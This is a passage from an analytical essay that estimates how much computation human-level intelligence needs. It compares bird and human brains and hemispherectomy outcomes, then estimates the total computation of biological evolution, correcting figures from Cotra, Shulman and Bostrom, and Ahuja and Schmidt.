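Birds are a better test because their brains became large independently of those of mammals. *Bird brains* reports that Olkowicz and colleagues counted about twice as many neurons in songbirds and parrots as in primates with brains of similar mass. These birds also have more of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculates from the same data that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

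A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has 2.2 billion neurons, of which 1.2 billion are in the pallium. It has 2.5 times as many neurons per gram as the human brain, but they are smaller and may each compute less.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on tasks adapted from tests for primates, and compared them with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult apes on tasks involving quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. A raven's pallium has roughly a fifth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex. If computation is proportional to the number of neurons, and the human brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, a raven's whole brain runs at about 2.5e13 FLOP/s.

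So a bird's brain can match an ape's on these tests with much less hardware. The result is less informative about humans. Eight birds is a small sample, and researchers have used the same kind of tests to compare apes with two-year-old children, so the tests don't measure adult human abilities such as writing computer programs or proving theorems, which no bird can do.

Neuron numbers also matter among birds. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium showed more innovation, such as finding new ways to get food. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a suggestion, based on comparisons of apes, crows and pigeons, that extra neurons may let an animal learn faster and more flexibly. If so, a smaller brain might still master some of the same tasks with more practice. Needing that practice would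 be a serious handicap for a short-lived animal, but much less of one for a machine that its builders could train for as long as they liked.

Crows and parrots also show that, as *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* points out, complex thinking doesn't require the brain architecture of a primate, or even of a mammal. The bird pallium lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex.

### Removing the parts that run the body

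A large part of the brain deals with movement, the senses and the state of the body, and a machine that only had to reason could leave that part out. We can guess its size from the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its weight. Scientific American gives humans a quotient of 7.5, so a typical mammal of human weight would have a brain of about 190 grams. If 190 grams is enough to run a body, running the body takes up only 13 per cent of the human brain.

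The true share of the brain that serves the body is probably higher, because people have skilful hands and use a lot of cortex for vision. But even if it were nine-tenths, leaving that part out would lower the estimate by only a factor of ten, from 1e15 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

The cerebellum, which contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, seems to matter for intelligence as well as for coordinating movement, its best-known role. It can seem the easiest part to remove because there are reports of people born without one who have normal intelligence, but *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) calls this a "neuromyth". It reports that all the well-studied cases included both movement problems, such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as late language, low intelligence and poor results at school. It adds that people with a damaged cerebellum may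 score in the normal range on standard tests but find it harder to learn new things.

The cases are too few to settle how much intelligence depends on the cerebellum. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a 2022 case study, notes that many people with the condition die early and that the data on survivors are inconsistent.

Leaving out the cerebellum would also reduce the brain's computation by less than the cerebellum's share of the neurons. Carlsmith reports that it weighs about 154 grams, a tenth of the brain, and uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. Most of its cells have only a few synapses, so an estimate of computation based on synaptic events might fall by about 10 per cent.

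### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to stop severe epilepsy. Many patients lose little measured ability. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study of 71 such patients by Pulsifer and colleagues. Of the 53 whose IQs the researchers could compare before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points, which is one standard deviation.

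More recent results are similar. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen’s encephalitis*, a 2026 review of a disease that inflames one hemisphere, cites a 2024 study of 44 patients in which 64 per cent were cognitively stable after surgery. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, a 2023 series of about 23 patients, reports that six had significant cognitive impairment. All the others could attend a normal school or one adapted to their movement difficulties, and two finished university.

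"Stable" can be misleading, because these patients were already ill before surgery. Seizures disturb the healthy half of the brain as well as the diseased half, so stopping them can raise a patient's scores and hide the effect of losing tissue. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery*, a 2023 meta-analysis that includes many smaller operations, found that IQ rose in 207 of the 327 children with individual results.

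Outcomes also depend heavily on the disease. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere grows abnormally large before birth. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* cites earlier studies in which 70 to 92 per cent of patients had moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery. The remaining hemisphere may have been abnormal too, so these results don't show what a healthy hemisphere can do alone.

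The two university graduates are better evidence than the averages, because they show that at least some people can reach a high level with one working hemisphere. But a hemisphere is half the cerebrum, so these cases lower the estimate of the capacity human intelligence needs by a factor of only about two, from 1e15 to 5e14 FLOP/s. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's total capacity, for which estimates differ by factors of thousands. Patients cannot show whether a hundredth of the brain would be enough, because nobody could survive the operation.

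### Brain size and test scores

If intelligence needed all the capacity it could get, people with larger brains should be more intelligent, and they are, but only slightly. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* compared brain scans with scores on four cognitive tests. Among its 18,426 participants, aged 44 to 81, the correlation between total brain volume and intelligence was 0.276 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300), according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

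*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of brain volume and intelligence, with more than 26,000 participants. Most of the reasonable ways of analysing the data gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. An earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.39 when it included only studies with better intelligence tests, so poor tests may hide part of the relationship.

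A correlation of 0.276 means that differences in brain volume account for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores (0.276 squared). People whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10 per cent) larger than average would score about 4 IQ points above the mean, on average. Men have substantially larger brains than women, but the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero. Brain volume is therefore not the main reason some people are more intelligent than others.

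Capacity could still be important. Almost all healthy adults have brains within about 30 per cent of the average size, so the studies can't show how well a brain a tenth of that size would work. Within this narrow range, size might predict intelligence poorly even if human intelligence required a large brain. Volume is also only a rough measure of computing capacity, since it doesn't show how many neurons a brain has or how well they are connected.

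### Capacity that makes up for noisy cells

Some of the brain's hardware may only compensate for the unreliability of neurons. A neuron given the same input twice may respond differently each time. One remedy is to average the responses of many neurons that represent the same quantity. If their errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of neurons, so the average of 100 neurons is ten times as accurate as one neuron. A digital computer can store the quantity as a single number, without this duplication.

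The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses many neurons to represent the same thing on a very large scale, probably because any one neuron would be too unreliable. Recordings partly support this. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If the brain used 100 neurons for every variable and a program could track the variables directly, the computation required might fall from 1e15 to about 1e13 FLOP/s.

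The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the network may be less redundant than it appears in the recordings. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may use only a few of the patterns that a network can produce. Carlsmith did not work out how much computation this approach would save, but would make it his first priority for further research.

Neurons are also slow, but this matters less to an estimate in FLOP/s. A hundred billion cells that each update 1,000 times a second perform 1e14 updates per second, and so do 100,000 circuits that each update a billion times a second. A machine with faster parts needs fewer of them, but it still does the same amount of computation. More reliable parts can reduce the amount of computation needed, so the noise in neurons is better evidence than their slowness that a mind made of other materials could use less.

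### Capacity that made the brain easier to find

A small brain that works may be harder to find than a large one. For example, the first network to imitate a single neuron took about a thousand times as much computation as a later one. Anyone judging the task by the first network would have greatly overestimated the computation it required.

Evolution may have had an even stronger tendency to add hardware. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6e9 bits. If the brain has 1e14 synapses and each stores 4.7 bits, the synapses hold nearly 80,000 times as much information as the genome. Genes therefore can't specify the synapses one by one. They have to give general rules for growing circuits, and learning has to supply most of the remaining detail. A mutation that makes more copies of a circuit may be fairly simple, while one that replaces the circuit's method with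 a better one may need many changes at once. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which works against this tendency, but selection can only favour efficient designs that mutations produce.

Learning within a lifetime could require extra capacity for a similar reason. Adam Marblestone, who advised on Carlsmith's study, suggested that the brain's neurons and synapses might all be there to make the brain more likely to reach a solution while learning. An adult might then use much less capacity to perform a skill than a child needs to learn it. A machine could be smaller than a brain if it copied the finished skill, but perhaps not if it had to learn the skill from the same experience.

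These possibilities don't rule out a weaker version of the third premise, in which evolution needed a brain of roughly human size to arrive at human intelligence, even if engineers can produce the same abilities with less hardware. Whether it needed one depends on how much searching evolution could do and how many of the brains it produced were not good enough.

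## Adding up the computation of evolution

Running a brain takes far less computation than finding a design for one. Similarly, opening a safe by trying one combination after another may take days, even though each try takes only seconds. Carlsmith's estimates for Open Philanthropy leave out the training or engineering that would produce a system able to do the brain's work.

Evolution searched by trial. Each animal tested a slightly different design by living with it, so the computation that went into the search is whatever all the animals' nervous systems did:

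evolution total = animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds of evolution

The result is an amount in FLOP, comparable with the 1e24 that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in thirty years.

Some people think the lifetime figure is the better guide to what it takes to produce intelligence. A commenter on the online essay *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* rejects the idea that evolution trained the brain. The commenter compares an AI system's training to what a person learns in about a billion seconds, and the system's program code to the genome. On this view, evolution did the job of the engineers who write the code.

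Whether to use the lifetime figure or the evolution total depends on how much of human intelligence is present at birth. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger Meandering Moose, explains that the lifetime figure fits if a newborn's brain is nearly blank and almost all of its later intelligence comes from learning. The evolution total fits if almost all of the work was in producing the newborn's brain and its rules for learning.

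### Counting insects

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined an argument by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. One version relies on evolutionary algorithms, programs that test many random variants of a design, keep the best ones and vary those again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution's search this way within a year.

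The estimate leaves out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to evolve the chemistry of the cell again, and the estimate can exclude the 4e30 to 6e30 bacteria and similar microbes alive today. It starts with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. It also counts neurons instead of animals, because a test of intelligence probably has to simulate a brain as it develops and learns, and testing is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation.

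1. About 1e19 insects are alive at any time.
2. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 1e5, there are 1e24 insect neurons. A honeybee has almost 1e6, but most small insects may have only a few thousand, so this figure is deliberately high.
3. Birds, reptiles, mammals and small crustaceans might raise the total tenfold, to 1e25.
4. Each neuron takes a certain number of FLOP/s to simulate.
5. Fitting a billion years into one year makes the required speed a billion times higher.

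The cost per neuron has by far the widest range. The table applies each of Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models to 1e25 neurons.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, summarised | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1e3 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2e6 | 1.2e40 | 4e47 |
| Detailed compartmental model | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1.2e43 to 1.2e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

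Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than their own inputs imply. It would be right only if each neuron required a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes.

The last column shows the total computation, which is the required speed multiplied by the 3.15e7 seconds in a year. Unlike the speed, the total doesn't depend on how long the replay takes. A computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed and would still perform 3e41 to 4e51 FLOP.

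The correction makes the search look harder. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as fast every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would increase speed by about 15 orders of magnitude, taking a machine like K to roughly 1e31 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the 1e34 required. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid much of natural selection's waste, which would lower the requirement by an unknown amount.

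### Counting worms

The best-known estimate of evolution's total computation comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra used biology to make several guesses about how much computation such an AI would need, took a weighted average, and worked out when that much would be available. The evolution total was the highest guess, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10 per cent.

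Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation in full:

1. Animals split from other complex life about 6e8 years ago, and almost all animals have neurons. Cotra rounds the time since then to 1e16 seconds.
2. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra uses 1e21.
3. Each worm performs about 1e4 FLOP/s, so together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s.
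4. Over 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e41 FLOP.

An estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s per worm fits the middle estimate for the human brain fairly well. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* puts the nematode *C. elegans* at about 5,000 synapses, so 1e4 FLOP/s is 2 FLOP/s per synapse. A human brain with 3e14 synapses that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 3 per synapse. But if simulating a neuron requires the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the worm's 302 neurons would need 3.6e8 FLOP/s, and the evolution total would rise to 4e45 FLOP.

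The uncertainty about the number of worms matters less, moving the total between 1e40 and 1e42. The length of time matters least, since using a full billion years would only triple the total.

Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s matches Shulman and Bostrom's lowest case before they speed it up, but only by coincidence. Cotra counts 3e23 worm neurons at 33 FLOP/s each and leaves out other small animals. Shulman and Bostrom count 1e25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. Using their neuron count with Cotra's 33 FLOP/s would raise Cotra's total to 3e42 FLOP.

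If a worm lives for 12 days, or about 1e6 seconds, Cotra's inputs imply that 1e31 worms have existed. That is near the bottom of Eric Baum's very rough estimate, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have lived on Earth. Each worm would perform only about 1e10 FLOP in its life, as much as ResNet-152 uses to label one picture, so the total is enormous because there were so many worms.

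### How little humans contribute

Today's 8 billion people, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform 8e24 FLOP/s, or 80 per cent of Cotra's estimate for all nematodes. But the human population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that before farming there were fewer than 1e7 people, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, ten million people living for 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, would have performed 1e35 FLOP. A century at today's population adds 2.5e34. Together that is about a millionth of Cotra's total. At 1e18 FLOP/s per brain, the human share would still be only about a thousandth. The choice between these two figures therefore has almost no direct effect on the evolution total. It matters only if the reasoning behind the higher figure also raises the estimate for a worm or an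 insect.

Almost none of the worms in the calculation were ancestors of humans. Cotra describes them as standing in for an "average ancestor", but the population of 1e21 covers a whole branch of the animal kingdom, and humans descend from a different branch. The total would be much smaller if it included only the populations humans descend from.

Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, made an estimate of this kind, in energy instead of FLOP. It divides human ancestry into seven stages, from single cells to hominids, and multiplies the energy each individual used by the size of the breeding population and the length of the stage. The population sizes are guesses, from 1,000 for primates and hominids to 1e8 for single cells. Winfield arrives at about 8,000 exajoules. (An exajoule is 1e18 joules.)

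The paper's inputs give only a tenth of that total. For example, 1,000 hominids who each used 8,500 kilojoules a day for 6 million years would have used 19 exajoules, but the paper lists 186. Every stage is too high by the same factor, so the sum should be about 800 exajoules.

At 5e13 FLOP per joule, the middle estimate for the human brain, all 800 exajoules would be enough for 4e34 FLOP. This estimate is generous, since most of the energy went to muscles, guts and other organs, but it is still less than a millionth of Cotra's total.

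Winfield calls the energy figure a lower bound because it leaves out every species that branched off from the human line. Human ancestors ate plants and insects, and the flowering plants needed insects to pollinate them. Winfield doubts that anyone could work out how much of Earth's other life was necessary for humans to evolve.

### The world the animals lived in

An animal's neurons respond to what it senses, and its survival depends on what its body does. Evolution took place in a physical world, which did not have to be computed. A computer that repeated evolution's search would have to provide a substitute for that world.

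Sempere argues that Cotra's total is too low for this reason, and gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Training AlphaGo required computing the state of the board as well as running the program's neural networks. Unlike a Go board, which is trivial to simulate, a planet may take substantial computation.

How much this adds depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Sempere's simple example is the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware that performs about 5e11 FLOP/s. His more complicated example is weather forecasting, for which one planned supercomputer was to run at 6e16 FLOP/s. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that simulating Minecraft over the whole of animal evolution would add 5e27 FLOP. Simulating the atmosphere would add 4e29 FLOP, based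 on an older Japanese machine, the Earth Simulator.

The figure for the atmosphere assumes that the Earth Simulator runs at full speed for a billion years. But the machine could simulate a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4e16 FLOP, so a billion years of weather would take about 1.5e28 FLOP. Either way, simulating the atmosphere would add less than a hundred-billionth to Cotra's total.

These examples make the problem look easier than it is, because one Minecraft world or one weather map doesn't include the food and terrain that 1e21 worms would need. Someone replying to Sempere tries to allow for this by starting with the computation the neurons need. If simulating them takes 1e25 FLOP/s, another 4e24 FLOP/s for their surroundings would raise the total by only 40 per cent. Spread over Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, 4e24 FLOP/s gives each ten-by-ten-metre square about 8e11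 FLOP/s. That is roughly what a graphics card provides, and graphics cards already draw detailed landscapes in real time.

That seems adequate for large animals, although the squares would have to exchange data constantly because water, air and animals cross their edges. It is much less convincing for worms, because each worm's share of the 4e24 is only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm a modest graphics card, at 1e11 FLOP/s, would bring the total to 1e48 FLOP, ten million times Cotra's. The reply suggests that worms matter little and that one card for each human-sized animal would be enough. But worms do all the computing in Cotra's calculation. If they matter too little for their surroundings to be simulated, they should be left out of the neuron total too.

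Most nematodes find their way by touch and by chemicals in the soil or water, so a simulated world for them would need realistic mud and smells more than realistic images.

Cotra expected brains to take more computation to simulate than their surroundings, partly because programs that play video games already use about as much computation as the games themselves. For very small brains, the surroundings seem to take more. Winfield describes a typical experiment in which researchers evolve a controller of up to about 100 artificial neurons for a simulated robot. A workstation tests 100 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, which takes about ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per test. Even at 1,000 FLOP/s each, 100 neurons need only 1e5 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a workstation can do. Most of the computation must therefore go to simulating the robot's body and the ground beneath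 it.

In Winfield's other example, Auerbach and Bongard used 100 years of processor time on a supercomputing cluster to evolve virtual creatures whose only task was to move across ridged, icy ground.

Jennifer Lin raised a related problem in a 2022 review of Cotra's report. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin thinks that repeating evolution would require a complex environment, a range of brain designs to search, and a way to couple the designs to the environment. Coupling them means simulating at least the relevant parts of bodies, such as eyes and limbs, so that a better brain leads to more offspring. Lin expects that engineers could build such a world, but that running it might take a large part of the total computation.

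Using real robots would avoid the need to simulate physics. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the robots could not run faster than real time, so repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years. They think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, suggested judging its importance by how much computation the environment needs compared with the neurons. If the environment adds 10 per cent, the difference is within the calculation's margin of error. If it needs ten times as much computation as the neurons, Cotra made a mistake, and 1e10 times as much would ruin the estimate. Nobody has yet worked out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligent animals, so all three remain possible.

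### Simulating every molecule

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that counting neurons is the wrong approach. During a person's life, the brain's activity changes the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity as training. Evolution instead changes DNA, through whatever affects survival. A stronger heart or a better gut can affect which animals reproduce, just as a cleverer brain can. On this view, neurons have no special status, and a true upper bound on evolution's computation has to include bodies and their surroundings down to the molecules.

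The post assumes one calculation per atom per second. It also assumes 1e28 atoms per person and 1e10 people, then multiplies by 1e6 to include other life and the environment. These inputs give 1e44 atoms and, over 1e16 seconds, 1e60 FLOP, but the post reports 1e40 atoms and 1e70 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also give 1e60 and think 1e70 is a typo.

The post acknowledges that one calculation per second is far too few to simulate molecules. Such simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (1e-15 seconds). At one FLOP per atom per step, the total would be 1e75 FLOP.

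Evolution did select whole animals, but that doesn't imply that its search performed 1e60 operations, just as a hurricane doesn't perform the arithmetic used to forecast it. The figure is an estimate of the computation needed to copy evolution exactly, and hardly anyone thinks an exact copy is necessary.

### What sunlight could pay for

Energy provides a limit that doesn't require counting animals. Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, starts with the most computing that Earth's energy could support and reduces it to allow for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps:

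1. Earth takes in about 4e24 joules a year from the Sun.
2. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, the Landauer limit is 3e-23 joules per bit. The year's energy would pay for about 1e47 erasures.
3. Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, where each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
5. Real physical systems use perhaps 1e4 to 1e5 times the minimum energy.
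6. Perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth of Earth's energy went into evolution.

Together these steps give a range of 1e34 to 1e37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 1e36, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years, and considers this a safe upper bound.

The last step may even be generous. Winfield cites an estimate that photosynthesis captures about 3,000 exajoules a year, less than a thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth. Nearly all animals live on this captured energy, either directly or by eating other animals.

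The same figure puts a ceiling on Shulman and Bostrom's highest totals. At the Landauer limit, 3,000 exajoules a year would be enough for about 1e51 bit erasures in a billion years at Earth's surface temperature. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, animals can't have performed 4e51 FLOP. Simulating their neurons in detail might still take that many, and Ahuja and Schmidt likewise warn that Erdil's bound doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate evolution.

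### Ahuja and Schmidt's revision

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter bound. The Landauer limit assumes perfect efficiency, so they replaced it with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule used by a person, since much of it only warmed the air or bounced back into space. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, uses one formula throughout:

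FLOP = energy available ÷ energy per FLOP

The energy per FLOP can be calculated by dividing either the brain's own power or the power a person gets from food by the brain's FLOP/s. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. Food supplies the whole body with about 100 watts, which gives 1e-13 joules per FLOP.

In a published draft, Ahuja and Schmidt report upper bounds of 6e40 FLOP by the brain method and 2e40 FLOP by the food method. Both bounds are a little below Cotra's 1e41, and the two conclude that the likely range is narrower than before.

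The published results don't seem to match the arithmetic. A billion years at 4e24 joules a year is 4e33 joules. Dividing by the energy per FLOP gives 2e47 FLOP using the brain's figure and 4e46 FLOP using the whole body's, both more than a million times the published ones.

The likely cause is that Ahuja and Schmidt used 1e9 seconds instead of 1e9 years. Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of about 1.74e17 watts. Over 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 1.74e26 joules, enough energy for 6.2e46 erasures at the Landauer limit. Their upper figure for the Landauer method is 6.19e46. The same mistake would make their other two bounds about 30 million times too low. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, which a higher value for the brain's FLOP/s could explain.

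The corrected bounds are far above Cotra's total. They are also higher than Erdil's because they treat all the sunlight that reaches Earth as if brains had used it. Counting only the energy that living things captured gives a tighter bound. Winfield estimates this energy at 5.7e12 exajoules since photosynthesis began, which would be enough for 3e44 FLOP at the brain's efficiency.

Nervous systems received only a small part of that energy. Suppose animals ate a tenth of the 3,000 exajoules captured each year and spent 2 per cent of what they ate on their nervous systems. Over a billion years, nervous systems would have used 6e27 joules, enough for 3e41 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain. Each of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a worm's neurons may be less efficient than a person's. Still, the result is close to Cotra's and doesn't depend on the number of worms.

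### The totals side by side

The table lists the estimates from smallest to largest, with the corrections described above.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 1e15 FLOP/s for thirty years | 1e24 |
| Winfield, human line | All energy used by direct ancestors, at the brain's efficiency | 4e34 |
| All humans | 1e7 people for 300,000 years, plus a century at today's population | 1e35 |
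| Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2e40 and 6e40 |
| Cotra | Neurons of 1e21 worms | 1e41 |
| Food energy | A guess at the energy used by all nervous systems, at the brain's efficiency | 3e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 1e25 neurons, simulated in different levels of detail | 3e41 to 4e51 |
| Winfield, all life | All energy captured by photosynthesis, at the brain's efficiency | 3e44 |
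| Erdil | Sunlight at the Landauer limit, reduced for waste | 1e45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, corrected | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 4e46 and 2e47 |
| Worms with graphics cards | Cotra's worms, each with its own simulated surroundings | 1e48 |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound* | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 1e60 |

Cotra's total is the most reasonable single estimate of how much computation animals' nervous systems performed, because an estimate based on the energy animals could have eaten gives a similar number. It is still uncertain by several orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody knows how many FLOP/s a small animal's neuron is equivalent to. The much higher totals either include energy that no brain received or estimate the computation needed to simulate animals and their world.

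Nobody has run a search of this size. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, which the worms in Cotra's calculation would together perform in about two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt doubt that the evolution total is a useful guide to what AI needs, because systems trained with far less computation can already do so much.

A search using 1e41 FLOP might also fail because it covers the wrong set of designs. Evolution could vary how a brain's parts connect, how they change during life and how signals pass back and forth between them, and Lin argues that researchers don't know how to specify that range of designs in a program. A range that is too narrow may leave out anything like a human brain, and the search may never find one if the range is too wide. In a discussion of *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), a reader suggested that Lin gave this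 problem about a 50 per cent chance of being real, that Cotra gave it 10 per cent, and that even 5 per cent was generous. Lin agreed that the dispute came from different intuitions, and wanted more research on how special the brain's design is.

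## Whether evolution's population, time and testing were required

Even if animals' nervous systems performed about 1e41 FLOP, as Cotra estimated, producing human intelligence might have taken much less computation. The fourth premise is that producing human intelligence required a very large population, tested in the real world over a very long time.

The best case for this premise begins with mutations, which are no more likely to happen when they would be useful. Selection can only remove some of the results, and a death carries very little information about which gene was at fault. Even a useful mutation can die out by chance. In the 1920s the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a population. Finally, animals in the wild may meet problems that the designers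 of an artificial test might not think of. If all this is right, producing human intelligence required an enormous number of lives.

### How much information selection adds

If each pair of animals has 16 young and only two survive to reproduce, the deaths cut the possibilities to an eighth. That is three bits, since each bit halves the possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to argue that mammals gain at most about one bit per generation.

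At that rate, if the worms in Cotra's calculation lived for 1e6 seconds each, animal evolution lasted 1e10 worm generations and added at most 1e10 bits. Each bit therefore took at least 1e21 lives and 1e31 FLOP.

If evolution can gain at most one bit of information per generation, a long search seems unavoidable. A larger population wouldn't raise that limit, which depends on the share of the young that die, so 10,000 worms would gain information as fast as 1e21 worms.

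In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that the limit is much higher for species that reproduce sexually. His model has G genes, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the fitter half of the young survive. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if the young differ only through mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also mix their genes.

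Mixing helps because each child takes each of its G genes from one parent or the other at random, like tossing G coins. The number of heads in G tosses typically differs from the average by about √G/2, so if G is large, siblings can differ by thousands of good genes, and removing the less fit half improves many genes at once. With 1e8 genes or other sites in the DNA, the limit is about 10,000 bits per generation. Evolution was probably slower than this, because real genes interact, whereas each gene in the model adds a fixed amount to fitness.

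Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection moves a population away from what chance alone would produce. If selection fixes n letters of DNA, for example, it has added 2n bits. The limit is:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, and C measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce. With N at 10,000 and C at 0.03, a sexual species could gain 600 bits per generation. In a million generations it could gain 6e8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because strong selection adds far less information for the same C, and changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

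The table applies these limits to the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. That is 240,000 generations of 25 years each.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits since the split |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per generation | 1 | 2.4e5 |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 1.4e8 |
| MacKay's model with 1e8 sites | 10,000 | 1e8, when no site is left to improve |

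The lowest total is 30 kilobytes, about the size of a 5,000-word essay. If the one-bit limit were right, selection could have added very little information to an ape's genes to produce a human's.

Selection also has to preserve its past gains, because new mutations keep damaging them. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives Yudkowsky's argument that this damage limits how much information selection can maintain in the whole genome. Each letter of mammalian DNA has about a 1e-8 chance of mutating per generation. If selection can repair only about one mutation per generation, it can maintain at most 1e8 letters, or 25 megabytes.

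Work by Hledík and colleagues suggests that this limit is also too low for sexual species. When selection on each site is weak, a population can maintain up to about N/μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the mutation rate. For 10,000 animals with C at 0.03, this is 3e10 bits, five times the capacity of the human genome, so genome size is a tighter limit than mutation.

### When a large population helps

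A large population produces rare mutations sooner. In a population of 10,000, where every animal carries two copies of each gene, a mutation at a particular letter occurs about once in 5,000 generations. If an improvement needs two such mutations in the same copy, and neither is useful alone, it may take 5e11 generations for both to occur at once. A population of 1e21 would produce 200,000 animals with both mutations each generation.

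So a huge population would have helped greatly if the path to intelligence had many gaps of this kind. But mutations in worms cannot spread to mammals, and the later ancestors of humans lived in small populations. Geneticists often use an effective population of about 10,000 in calculations about human evolution. The last steps to human intelligence therefore probably did not require an enormous population.

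Small populations can also cope with noise better than Haldane's calculation suggests. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of only 40 with 1,000 sites in its DNA. The good version of any one site raised fitness by 1 per cent, too little for selection to favour it reliably in such a small population. Each site ended up only slightly better than chance, with about 0.09 bits of information. But together the sites held 88 bits, and the trait they controlled was far from anything chance would produce. Selection can therefore improve a trait that depends on many genes even when each gene's effect is too small to stand out from chance.

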